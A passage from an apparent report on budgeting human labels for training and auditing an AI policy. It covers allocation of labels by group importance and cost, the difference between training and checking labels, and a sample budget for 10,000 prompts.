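Here w is the importance of the group, A is the variation in human answers that the machine's predictions don't explain, and c is the cost of a label. Suppose an error on a medical prompt matters nine times as much as one on an ordinary prompt, a doctor's label costs four times as much as an ordinary one, and the unexplained variation is the same for both groups. The medical group then gets 1.5 times as many labels. Nobody knows A in advance, so the method estimates it from the labels as they arrive.

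Dividing labels unevenly between groups saved up to 22.7% of the labels in a simulation, but only up to 4.5% in a real survey with 68 questions, compared with giving every group the same number. Kim calculates that varying the sampling rate between two groups saves up to 12.9% when the R² of the machine's predictions of people's answers is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. A project that divides its audit evenly therefore loses little, unless its groups differ greatly in importance or cost. In constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied, Ye and colleagues reduced the error by up to 40%.

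### Labels for training and labels for checking

The studies of allocation mostly concern labels used to measure something, such as an error rate. Kim contrasts these with the labels in active learning, which are used to train a model. Training labels should go where they improve the policy most, even if that makes them unrepresentative. Labels used to check the trained policy should represent the prompts it will face, and they must be kept out of its training.

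Here is one possible budget for the 10,000 prompts:

| Purpose | Labels | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the disputed prompts | 2,300 | 192 |
| Random audit of the skipped prompts | 300 | 25 |
| Second labels on audited prompts | 100 | 8 |
| Comparing the final policy with the random baseline | 500 | 42 |
| Total | 3,200 | 267 |

More than a quarter of the labels don't train the policy, but the total is still less than a third of the number needed to label every prompt. The last 500 labels should come from a fresh random sample of prompts, where people compare the two policies' responses.

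The number of training labels is the hardest to set in advance. A practical approach is to buy them in batches, train after each batch, and stop when the score on a fixed set of checking labels no longer improves. Ji and colleagues' experiments used between 16,000 and 43,000 labels, depending on the threshold. The average test score rose from 58.1 with 16,000 labels to 59.0 with 32,000, but was no higher with 43,000 (58.8). These differences are small and may be partly chance.

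The audit's result goes out of date as training changes the policy's responses. A project that trains in five rounds and audits 300 skipped prompts in each needs 1,500 audit labels, or 125 hours of work. The project can add each round's audited prompts to the training data after recording the result, as long as the next audit uses new prompts.
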